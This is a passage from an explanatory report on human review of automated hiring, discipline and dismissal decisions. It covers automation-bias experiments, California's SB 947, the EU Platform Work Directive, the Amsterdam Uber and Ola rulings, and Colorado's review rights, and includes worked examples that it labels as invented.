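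None of the experiments described here compared reviewers who judged a file first with reviewers who saw the score first, or tested whether having to write down a reason improved decisions. The case for judging first rests on the argument that it prevents anchoring. Having to write reasons could make reviewers think, or they could learn to enter the same stock phrase, such as "insufficient experience", every time. People interviewed by the Joint Research Centre asked for guidance, which suggests that a short list of grounds for overriding the tool may be more useful than an empty box. These arguments make both methods reasonable to try, but an employer should check whether they improve decisions.

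Dell'Acqua argues that employers may get better decisions from people by giving them a less accurate tool or, preferably, one designed to keep them alert. Taken literally, the first idea conflicts with his own figures. Recruiters using the 75% accurate tool spent 30 seconds on each application and made the correct decision 75% of the time, while the 85% accurate tool would have been correct 85% of the time without them. Using the less accurate tool makes sense only if a person has to make the decision anyway, for legal or moral reasons, and even then applicants might object to an employer that chose it on purpose. A tool that withholds its recommendation in doubtful cases might keep reviewers alert without adding errors, but he didn't test one.

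### Software interviews and people decide

In all these arrangements, the software makes a recommendation and a person reacts to it. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of labour, in which software interviewed applicants and recruiters decided whom to hire. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, to be interviewed by an AI voice agent, or to choose between the two. In every group, human recruiters based their decisions on the interview and a standardised test. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines.

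AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Because the last two increases are nearly equal, the extra recruits seem to have been about as likely as the others to stay for the first month. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse.

The design avoids some, but not all, of the causes of automation bias. A recruiter who gets an interview record without a recommendation has no score to anchor on or verdict to defer to. But the software still influences the decision by choosing which answers to follow up, and the recruiter can't weigh something it never asked about.

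AI interviews also saved less human work than one might expect. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of those interviews. The extra review time may partly explain the better results, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of interview quality.

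The experiment shows that software can do the interviewing for these jobs without making the recruiters' decisions worse. It doesn't show that recruiters decided better than software would have, because software didn't make the decisions in any group. It also doesn't show that the same approach would work for a senior post, where the interview may matter more and the employer hires one person instead of hundreds.

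### When a person improved the result

The clearest improvement over a tool came at Jobindex, where recruiters made the group of people contacted more balanced than the tool's recommendations. They could read CVs, ignore the list and search for people the tool hadn't recommended. More balanced groups don't seem to have meant worse matches, since candidates in them were no less likely to respond positively. This result is about fairness, though, and doesn't show that recruiters predict job performance better than the tool does.

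Reviewers did poorly when they had no information that the tool lacked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the tools used only facts that the professionals could also see. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged applications built from the same survey that the tools' designers had used. A reviewer in that position can apply her own view of fairness, which may be valuable. But when she disagrees with the tool about who will perform better, she is relying on her own weighing of the same facts, which has usually been less accurate than a calculation.

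Extra information helps only if the reviewer uses it well. The managers Hoffman and colleagues studied could interview applicants and read their résumés, but their exceptions to the tool's recommendations were still associated with shorter job tenure. They generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks, where a questionnaire captures less of what matters.

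For the applicant with the two-year gap, a reviewer has a good chance of improving on the tool if she knows from his covering letter why he was out of work. If she has only the facts the model had, she can add at most the view that a gap shouldn't count against anyone. She should raise that with whoever can change the weight the model gives to gaps, because overriding individual scores leaves the rule in place for everyone whose file she doesn't open.

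## Reviewing a proposed dismissal, suspension or disciplinary measure

In the hiring experiments, reviewers did poorly when they had only the facts the tool had used. Someone reviewing a proposed dismissal can usually read the worker's appraisals and personnel file, look at finished work, talk to colleagues, and ask the worker what happened. Much of this information never went into the tool. There are also fewer cases than in hiring, so the reviewer may have 40 minutes for each one instead of four.

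Mistakes usually do more immediate damage, too, because a wrongly dismissed worker loses a wage they already rely on, while a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at a job. The California Senate's labour committee recounts the case of a worker named Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. The company's systems then locked him out, and he was escorted out of the building while his manager watched, unable to stop it. The company took three weeks to find the cause. An earlier manager, who had recently lost his own job, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, and the software had carried out a dismissal that nobody had decided on. Diallo got his job back but not the three weeks' pay. His colleagues seemed distant afterwards, and he eventually left.

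The review has to finish before the measure takes effect. If the employer fears violence or theft in the meantime, it can send the worker home on full pay. A false alarm then costs the employer a few days' wages and harms the worker much less than an unpaid suspension would.

### What California's SB 947 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and employers must comply from 1 July 2027. The act covers any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, if that output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the covered systems could include productivity scores, attendance analytics and customer-rating systems.

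The definition excludes databases, calculators, spam filters and tools that manage identity and access. It might therefore exclude the software that dismissed Diallo, which seems to have acted on a missing contract renewal without scoring him. The Senate committee had offered his case as an example of what the bill was meant to address.

An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the tool's output when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

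| Reliance on the output | What SB 947 requires |
|---|---|
| sole | the employer may not do this |
| primary | a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must give the worker a written notice and, on request, a description of the worker's data |
| less than primary | none of these duties |

Corroboration means checking a tool's output against evidence before acting on it. SB 947 gives examples of evidence the reviewer may use: managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. The reviewer's manager can't lawfully overrule her and use the output, but the employer can still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

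The notice must reach the worker at the same time as the decision, in plain language and separately from other messages. It must state that the employer relied primarily on a tool, that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the tool's output, and that the employer may not retaliate. It must also name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the personal data the tool used. The act does not require the employer to hear the worker before it decides.

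SB 947 doesn't define "primarily". The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, complained about this in a letter to the bill's author, and lawyers in the National Law Review expect the courts to have to settle it. Suppose attendance software flags a worker, and her manager adds two lukewarm appraisals before dismissing her. Nobody can say whether the flag was 40% or 70% of the reason. A cautious employer could ask whether it would have dismissed her without the flag and, if not, treat its reliance on the flag as primary. This is only a rule of thumb, and a court may use a different test.

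The duty to corroborate doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the applicant with the two-year gap. It also excludes independent contractors, including many people who find work through apps. Earlier versions covered contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. Uber and Lyft objected that Californian law already gave drivers an appeals process for deactivations and, since 2025, a way to bargain over them collectively. That argument is reasonable for their drivers, but the legislature also excluded all other contractors.

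The act may also not apply to a unionized workforce. A collective agreement can waive the act in clear terms if the agreement covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management.

### An attendance flag

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* illustrates corroboration with software that flags an employee as chronically absent based on her time cards. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. The example is good, but it assumes that the reviewer opens the file.

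The numbers here are invented. A warehouse schedules a worker for 60 shifts over three months, and the time clock has no entry for her for 11 of them, or 18%. The software flags anyone who misses more than 10% of their shifts, so it flags her, and the employer proposes to dismiss her.

| What the reviewer consults | What she finds | Absences still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| time records | no clock-in on any of the 11 days | 11 |
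| personnel file | approved leave to care for a sick parent on nine of those days | 2 |
| the worker | she had swapped one shift with a colleague, and a message from her supervisor confirms it | 1 |

A reviewer who only rereads the time records finds that the software counted the 11 absences correctly. She would have caught a counting error, such as a rest day treated as a shift. If she had also checked colleagues' records, she might have noticed a morning when the clock was broken and nobody's arrival registered. But the firm keeps approved leave in another system, which the software doesn't read, so she can't tell from the time records whether any of the absences were approved.

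The personnel file explains nine of the missed shifts, and the conversation with the worker explains one more. That leaves one unexplained absence in 60 shifts, which might justify a word from her supervisor. Checking the file and talking to her should take no more than 40 minutes in total. Asking the worker is especially useful when the employer's records are wrong or incomplete. In this case, she knows about the shift swap and can tell the reviewer where to find proof of it. The reviewer should also check her account against the supervisor's message.

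The first check alone may satisfy SB 947. The person must corroborate the decision using either the data behind the tool's output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". Because either is enough, a reviewer can apparently reread the same 11 blanks and truthfully notify the worker that a person corroborated the output, even though she lost her job over leave her employer had approved.

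The wording may allow a better reading, because the reviewer has to corroborate the *decision*. The time records show that the worker was absent, but they don't show absence without permission, which would justify a dismissal. A court could hold that rereading the records corroborates the number of absences but not the dismissal. No court has yet considered the question.

The worker would also have other protection. Dismissing someone for taking legally protected leave is generally unlawful however the employer reached the decision, and SB 947 separately forbids using a tool to break employment law. But she would bring a claim under those rules after losing her job, whereas corroboration is supposed to stop the mistake beforehand.

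Some reports describe a stricter law than the one Newsom signed. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says people must provide their own evidence to support an automated decision. An earlier version of the bill came much closer to requiring this.

### How the investigation dropped out

SB 7, the predecessor of SB 947, went much further. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the bill applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. It also covered contractors and usually required notice before an employer used a tool. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that when a decision relied primarily on a tool, a person would have had to review evidence such as performance evaluations, personnel files, peer reviews and work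 products.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. He agreed that unregulated tools could harm workers, but he thought the bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and did little about actual misuse. He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as a tool's main data, because employers could use good ratings to reward staff. For discipline and dismissal, he first wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new regulations worked. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, disagreed and promised a new proposal in 2026 (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

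McNerney's second bill dropped the advance notices and the provisions on applicants, and later the limits on customer ratings, but it was stricter about dismissals. In the March 2026 version, whenever a tool assisted with a disciplinary decision, a human reviewer had to conduct an independent investigation and compile supporting information.

Employers' associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that this requirement applied equally whether the tool informed 1% or 99% of a decision. A manager who glanced at an attendance dashboard before giving a warning for something else might have had to carry out a full investigation. They also feared having to hand over the evidence, which could include confidential interviews and legal advice. Local governments added that many of their employees could already appeal under collective agreements, and that small human-resources departments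 would struggle with the work.

By June, the bill required an investigation only where the employer relied primarily on the tool, which addressed the complaint about the 1%. An amendment of 21 August then removed the investigation requirement. The marked-up bill shows "independent investigation" struck out and permission to use the tool's own data added. The amendment also removed the worker's right to see the supporting evidence and her right to a copy of up to 12 months of her own data.

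The arguments for the August change support matching the effort of a review to the stakes and the kind of evidence, but they don't justify letting an employer dismiss someone without opening her file. Sometimes the tool's data is the best evidence available. If security software reports that an employee copied 4,000 customer records to a private account, the log may settle the matter, and colleagues' opinions would add little. An investigation is also too much work for a small penalty such as a first written warning. But neither the veto message nor the complaint about the 1% included a request to let employers dismiss people without opening their files.

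The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that workers needed a person between them and the software. It cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder poll in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers polled, let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder serves job-seekers, so its poll deserves the same caution as others of this kind.

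The unions' examples are more persuasive. The unions described Amazon Flex, an app through which drivers sign up to deliver parcels. According to the federation, it penalises drivers for delays they can't control, such as a traffic jam or a locked gate, and late deliveries can lead to automatic dismissal. A reviewer who only reread the delivery times would confirm that the driver was late without learning that a gate was locked, which the driver could explain in one sentence. However, Flex drivers are independent contractors, so the final act doesn't protect them.

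The changes didn't win over the opponents. The Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill four days after the August amendment. After the bill passed, the California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that it regulated low-risk uses and created legal risk. The unions accepted the weaker text, and when Newsom signed it, their president, Lorena Gonzalez, praised it as one of four first-in-the-nation laws on AI at work. Even the weaker text gives employees a new protection, because an employer can no longer let software dismiss them without anyone checking.

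### The privacy regulations may require more

The Business Software Alliance objected mainly that SB 947 overlapped with the state privacy agency's regulations, whose duties start six months earlier, on 1 January 2027. The overlap may help workers, because the regulations count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer analyses the output together with other information relevant to the decision. Someone who rereads only the time records may satisfy SB 947 but fail that test.

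Under the privacy rules, the dismissal would then count as one made with automated technology. The employer would owe the worker a notice before using the tool and, in general, a way to opt out or appeal to a person. SB 947 expressly leaves these regulations in force for businesses subject to the state's privacy act, so those businesses have a good reason to open the file whatever SB 947 permits. Employers that the privacy act doesn't cover, such as public bodies, lack that reason.

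### Proving a breach and paying for it

A dismissed worker seldom knows how much her employer relied on a tool, so Section 1526.1(c) shifts the burden of proof to the employer once someone has shown that it used a tool to make the decision. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the tool or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. This will be difficult for an employer that kept no record of the review, even if a manager carried it out conscientiously.

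The trigger, however, refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", even though the amendments had removed deactivations from the rest of the bill and left disciplinary and termination decisions. On a literal reading, the burden might not shift when an employer dismisses someone. The Senate's floor analysis describes the trigger as covering disciplinary and termination decisions, which is surely what the legislature meant, but an employer's lawyer could still argue for the literal reading.

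The amendments to SB 947 removed the worker's right to sue under it. She can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, or a public prosecutor may take the case. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also be asked for punitive damages and legal fees.

Whether this will deter anyone depends on how often the state investigates. When the bill still covered contractors, the commissioner's office expected up to 4,000 complaints a year. It estimated that investigating another 285 cases would cost about $5.1 million a year, or nearly $18,000 each. On those figures, it would investigate about one complaint in 14 and might spend far more on a case than it recovered in penalties. The final act covers fewer people, so complaints and costs may both be lower.

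Forty minutes of a reviewer's time still costs less than the $500, so an employer that expects to be caught would save money by doing the review, but one that doesn't may prefer to decide that its reliance on the tool was never "primary" and send no notice. The worker then has no document showing that a tool was involved, so she is unlikely to complain about it.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

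The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives the most detailed protection to some of the people California left out. It covers work organised through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing and food delivery. Its rules on automated systems protect both employees and self-employed people, and apply to systems that make decisions or support them.

Article 10(5), on oversight, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still flag a courier for suspected fraud, but it can't lock the account by itself. A platform that wants to act at three in the morning on a passenger's report of a drunk driver needs somebody on duty at that hour.

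The platform must also evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it, at least every two years and with the involvement of workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take steps to prevent this from happening again, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The directive requires enough staff for this work, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. That protection could have helped the Polish job advisers, whose managers discouraged overrides. SB 947 has no equivalent for reviewers. It bars retaliation against employees who use their rights under the act or help to enforce it, but doesn't require reviewers to have any training or authority.

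Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss the facts with a contact person who has the competence and authority to clarify them. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes a worker's account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

The worker can then request a review, and the platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

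These two deadlines run from different dates. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 11 March, the platform has until 25 March to reply. But the deadline for correcting a wrongful suspension is 15 March. A courier should therefore ask immediately, and a platform that wants to meet both deadlines can't use the whole two weeks for its reply.

Article 11 leaves existing national procedures for discipline and dismissal as they are. It doesn't apply to people who count as business users under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which gives traders who sell through a platform their own right to reasons.

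Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally doesn't impose duties on a private company until a state has done this. A courier in a country that misses the deadline would meanwhile rely on other law, including the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Platforms that operate in several countries will need to check each country's law, because states can give workers more protection than the directive requires.

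The directive doesn't specify what a human being must do to have "taken" a decision, so it may allow a tired employee to click "confirm" on 80 suspensions. The best guidance comes from a Dutch court that had to decide, under the GDPR, whether Uber's staff had really been involved in its decisions.

### What the Amsterdam court wanted Uber and Ola to prove

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, after it closed their accounts over alleged fraud. They argued that software had in effect dismissed them, and they wanted to know how. Other drivers brought a similar case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain.

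Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that its software only flagged possible fraud, which specialists on a risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account permanently. In theory, this is a stronger safeguard than SB 947's single reviewer, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated.

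The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. It wanted evidence that the employees had actually influenced the outcome, not just a description of the procedure. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or level of knowledge the employees had, and it hadn't given the drivers a chance to be heard before closing their accounts. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as solely automated and ordered Uber to explain the logic behind them.

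In Ola's case, the software deducted money from drivers' earnings for rides it classified as invalid. The District Court had already held that nobody was meaningfully involved in those deductions. The Court of Appeal also required Ola to disclose information about other automated assessments, including a score for the probability that a driver would commit fraud. Both companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters, but the court largely rejected these arguments.

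Uber's defence might well have succeeded with better evidence. The court didn't rule out software that detects fraud, or a remote team that reviews its findings. But only Uber could show what happened in Kraków, and it gave a general account of its process when it needed proof about the individual drivers. For each dismissal, a similar employer would want a record of who reviewed the case, what they knew about the tool, which evidence they read besides its output, what the worker said in reply, and why they decided as they did.

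The drivers had won only an explanation, and in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two of them the information it owed. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties.

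## Reconsidering a decision that someone contests

The Uber drivers had to go to court just to learn why they had lost their accounts, and even a full explanation would not have given the accounts back. To get a bad decision changed, a person has to find out that a tool was involved, get an explanation, correct any wrong data, state their case, and have someone make the decision again. This last step, reconsideration, happens only if the affected person asks for it, unlike the reviews an employer schedules.

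Colorado has put the fullest version of this procedure into law. SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains that the older act would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their tools' impact every year. The new act drops both duties, so Colorado now depends more on rejected and dismissed people to notice mistakes and object.

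However, more people can object under Colorado's act than under most comparable laws. It covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the result. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), an employer can't avoid the act by having a person review every output. If a tool ranks 1,000 applicants for one job, all 999 unsuccessful applicants may have rights under the act, including those whose applications the recruiter read.

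Colorado's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, proposed rules in August 2026, revised them in October and adopted a final version in November. The August proposal, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), describes a reviewer's work in unusual detail. It can help employers understand that work, but the final version sets out their exact duties.

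### From the notice to the request

An employer in Colorado must tell people about the tool before using it, and a prominent notice near the application form is enough. After a rejection or other adverse outcome, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and to explain the person's rights. Without this second notice, an applicant with a two-year employment gap gets an ordinary rejection email and has no particular reason to contest it.

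He also needs to know why he was unsuccessful. The August proposal would have required the employer to give the principal reasons, and citing its "internal standards" would not have been enough. The employer would also have had to disclose any score it relied on, the data behind the score, and any fact that led to automatic rejection. An employer that could not explain how its tool had influenced the decision would have been in breach. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that the October draft still required employers to disclose the reasons, the score and any fact that led to automatic rejection.

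Without reasons, the applicant can only ask someone to look again, but if he knows the gap counted against him, he can send a letter from his doctor. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the rules, similarly argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that people have to be able to identify the grounds of a decision before they can challenge it.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation the GDPR requires for an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula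 nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Employers could use that method for hiring scores by telling the applicant with the gap that he would have passed if he had been out of work for about four months or less, or had held the certificate. He can understand this without mathematics and see what to dispute. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The ruling concerns solely automated decisions, so it is less useful to someone whose application a recruiter really considered.

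The next step is to correct wrong data. In Colorado, a person can ask for instructions on how to see and correct personal data that is factually incorrect or materially inaccurate. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that employers don't have to correct opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. So the applicant can't demand that the employer raise his score of 0.29. But if the employer has wrongly recorded that he lacks the certificate, he can have the record corrected. Under the August proposal, he could then ask the employer to decide again using the correct data, and in the invented model his score would rise to 0.57, above the pass mark of 0.40. If he skipped this step, a reviewer might read the same wrong record and reject him again.

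The right to correction doesn't help if the data is accurate but the tool draws a bad conclusion from it. An applicant who really was out of work for two years has no error to correct. A worker whose manager rated her two out of five can't have the rating corrected either, because it is an opinion, even if the tool used it to recommend her dismissal. Both need a person to consider what the data means.

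People who contest a decision also need a chance to give the reviewer new information. The August proposal required a request form on which people could explain their objection, identify the information they disputed and add evidence. A reviewer who reopens the file without hearing from the applicant will probably reach the same result as the tool, since the file may not include the reason for the gap.

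### The five requirements for the reviewer

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists five elements in the signed act's definition of meaningful human review. The August proposal filled in most of them.

| The reviewer must | What the August proposal added |
|---|---|
| have authority to approve, modify or override the decision | where feasible, she did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did; senior managers may not steer her or retaliate |
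| consider primary evidence | she knows the subject well enough to judge that evidence |
| have training for the review | it covers accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considers, and the subject of the decision |
| not default to the tool's output | no decision tool may assist her, and her reasons must refer to this person's evidence |
| have information about the tool's inputs, limitations and principal factors | the employer keeps a record of her access to it |

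Primary evidence means the material the score was meant to summarise, such as a résumé, a certificate or a piece of finished work. A language model's summary of the résumé wouldn't qualify on any sensible reading.

The hardest thing to prove is that a reviewer did not default to the tool's output, because her decision looks the same whether she agreed after an hour's thought or none. Her written reasons help if they mention facts that she could have learnt only from the file. The last two requirements in the table also conflict, because learning how the tool scored someone can anchor her judgement. She should therefore judge the evidence before she looks at what the tool did.

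A reviewer can meet these requirements without making the decision afresh. In one of the August examples, a shop's tool refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. According to the example, she doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence.

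If an employer copied that approach, the applicant with the gap would lose again, because the tool worked as designed and 0.29 is less than 0.40. His best protection is another part of the proposal, which says a review would likely include new evidence if the tool had lacked important information or the case was unusual. He would therefore do much better to write "I was ill, and here is my doctor's letter" than "please reconsider". But an employer shouldn't make the quality of a review depend on whether the applicant knows this. The act requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, which is a good reason to read the file even when the tool has worked perfectly.

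The proposal also described a full reversal as an indication that a review was meaningful. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the 26 October hearing disagreed about whether to judge reviews by their independence and quality or by whether the outcome changes. Quality is the better test. A reviewer who reverses every decision is no more careful than one who confirms them all, and an employer that wants to look compliant could reverse a few decisions that cost little to change.

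### How much review an employer can refuse

Colorado's act requires employers to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and doesn't define the phrase. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that advises employers, asked what that standard would mean for employers that hire in large numbers.

The August proposal answered with seven factors:

- the type of review
- the size of the harm
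- whether the harm can be reversed
- the value of looking at the available evidence
- the employer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

No single factor would decide whether a review was reasonable, and the employer would need specific evidence to prove that it wasn't. The proposal presumed that review was reasonable when someone suffered a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its examples involve housing, and it doesn't specify whether a job counts. Someone dismissed from their only job would have a much stronger claim than someone rejected for one of 30 jobs they applied for. The final rules also set out when a company can decline a request, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

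The time an employer needs for reviews depends mainly on how many people ask for one. If 5% of 999 unsuccessful applicants ask and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs about 17 hours. If 30% ask, it needs 100 hours for one vacancy, and a small firm could fairly object. The words "to the extent" suggest a compromise, in which an employer that doesn't have time for 300 full reviews still checks the particular fact each person disputes. An employer could also discourage requests by making the form tedious. The August proposal was meant to prevent this by requiring as few steps as possible and forbidding employers to make people create a new account.

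An applicant whom the employer wrongly refuses can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Enforcement may also start late, because xAI, an AI company, has challenged the act in federal court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion from xAI to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to file that motion. Even once enforcement starts, the department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise doesn't bind the department and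 leaves businesses uncertain. It won't reassure applicants either, since most bad reviews are probably careless rather than intentional.

### The equivalent rights elsewhere

| Law | When the right arises | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | a tool materially influenced an adverse decision | notice, explanation, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
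| UK GDPR, Article 22C | a significant decision was solely automated | information about the decision, and ways to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it |
| California's privacy regulations | a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | a way to opt out beforehand or, instead, an appeal to a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | a decision based on a high-risk tool's output significantly affects someone, who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |

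Article 22C has no exception for reviews that would cost too much, so a British employer that automatically rejects 400 people has to give all of them the four safeguards. The ICO's draft guidance treats human intervention and contesting a decision as separate subjects, so a reply from a member of staff may not cover both. The article's weakness is that an employer won't set up any safeguards if it wrongly believes its managers are making the decisions.

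California gives people a right to opt out of automated decisions, so employers need another way to assess those who do. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), one exception lets an employer refuse the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who understands the output and has the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider whatever the person submits in support. A separate exception lets an employer offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants may therefore get no appeal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the thresholds in California and Colorado "vastly different", and an applicant in Colorado will often have rights that a Californian with the same score lacks.

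Article 86 of the AI Act gives rejected applicants a right to an explanation of a tool's role in the decision, but no right to have the decision reconsidered. For that, they would need another law, such as the GDPR or, for people who work through an app, the Platform Work Directive, which sets a two-week deadline for a reply. Article 86 also applies only to high-risk tools. Since the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk employment tools to 2 December 2027, applicants probably can't use the article before then.

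### Whether review on request can replace review beforehand

California's human-appeal exception lets an employer offer an appeal after the decision instead of a choice before it. An employer could be tempted by the same reasoning to let its tool reject people without human review and have a person look only at disputed cases.

Reviewing only the rejections that applicants contest has strong advantages. A reviewer needs 63 hours to read all 940 rejected applications, and she spends most of that time on people any recruiter would have turned down. If 47 applicants ask for a review, she can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in 16 hours. She also gets better information, because applicants who write in to explain a gap or send a certificate supply facts that the tool didn't have.

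The argument fails if the people with good grounds for complaint don't complain. Colorado will have no figures until its law starts, and the August proposal would have required employers to record each review, but not to publish the totals. American health insurance offers a rough comparison. The health-policy organisation KFF found that in 2023, patients in Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled people) appealed only 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

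If 94 of the 940 rejections are mistakes and the 94 people behave like those patients, 11 will ask for a review, 9 will succeed, and 85 will stay wrongly rejected. A reviewer who reads everything beforehand and catches only half the mistakes would correct 47. At the same success rate, review on request would correct as many only if about six in ten of the wrongly rejected applicants asked for it.

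The comparison is loose, since patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal than patients with weak ones. But applicants are in a worse position to appeal than patients are. A patient knows which treatment the insurer refused, often has a doctor to argue for it, and usually still needs it a month later. An applicant has typically moved on to other applications by then. Applicants who do contest a decision are likely to be those who write easily and know their rights, and they may not be the people the tool treats worst.

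The other difficulty is how long the process can take. Under the August timetable, an employer that rejects someone on 1 March can send the notice as late as 31 March. If the applicant asks for a review the next day, the employer has 45 days, until 16 May, to answer. By then someone else has probably been doing the job for weeks. The proposal called for employers to suspend the adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but suspending a rejection means holding the vacancy open, and few employers will consider it possible to do that for the full 76 days.

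Review on request therefore does not replace review beforehand when someone could lose a job or an income they already have. It is more defensible in a large hiring round, where an employer may be unable to read every application before deciding. Even then, it works only if the employer sends the explanation immediately and answers a request for review while the job is still open.

### A misread licence

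In an invented case, a Colorado firm advertises for an electrician with a journeyman's licence. A language model checks each résumé against the requirements and gives a score out of 100, and the firm automatically rejects everyone below 60. One applicant has written "JW lic., current" on her résumé. The model fails to recognise the abbreviation, records that she has no licence and scores her at 48. The firm's notice gives the lack of a licence as the main reason, so she replies with a copy of her licence.

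The reviewer starts with the reply, the licence, the full résumé and the advertisement, without looking at the score. She looks up the licence in the state's register to check that it was valid when the woman applied. After writing down her own view, she reads the tool's findings on each requirement and the provider's notes on the tool's limitations. She also needs a few applications from people the firm interviewed, or she won't know what standard the other applicants had to meet.

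The reviewer now has to decide whether the applicant should have had an interview. Having a licence doesn't settle this, because a licensed electrician might still lack the experience the firm asked for. Here, the reviewer finds the applicant stronger than two of the people the firm interviewed and overrides the rejection.

The firm can also correct the record and run the tool again. A new score of 66 would show that the misreading alone caused the rejection. But the reviewer shouldn't give that score as her reason, because she would be relying on the tool that made the mistake. The August proposal similarly allowed an employer to repeat the original process with corrected data but barred decision tools from assisting the human review.

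Her record should include:

- her name, authority and relevant training
- when she opened the case and when she finished it
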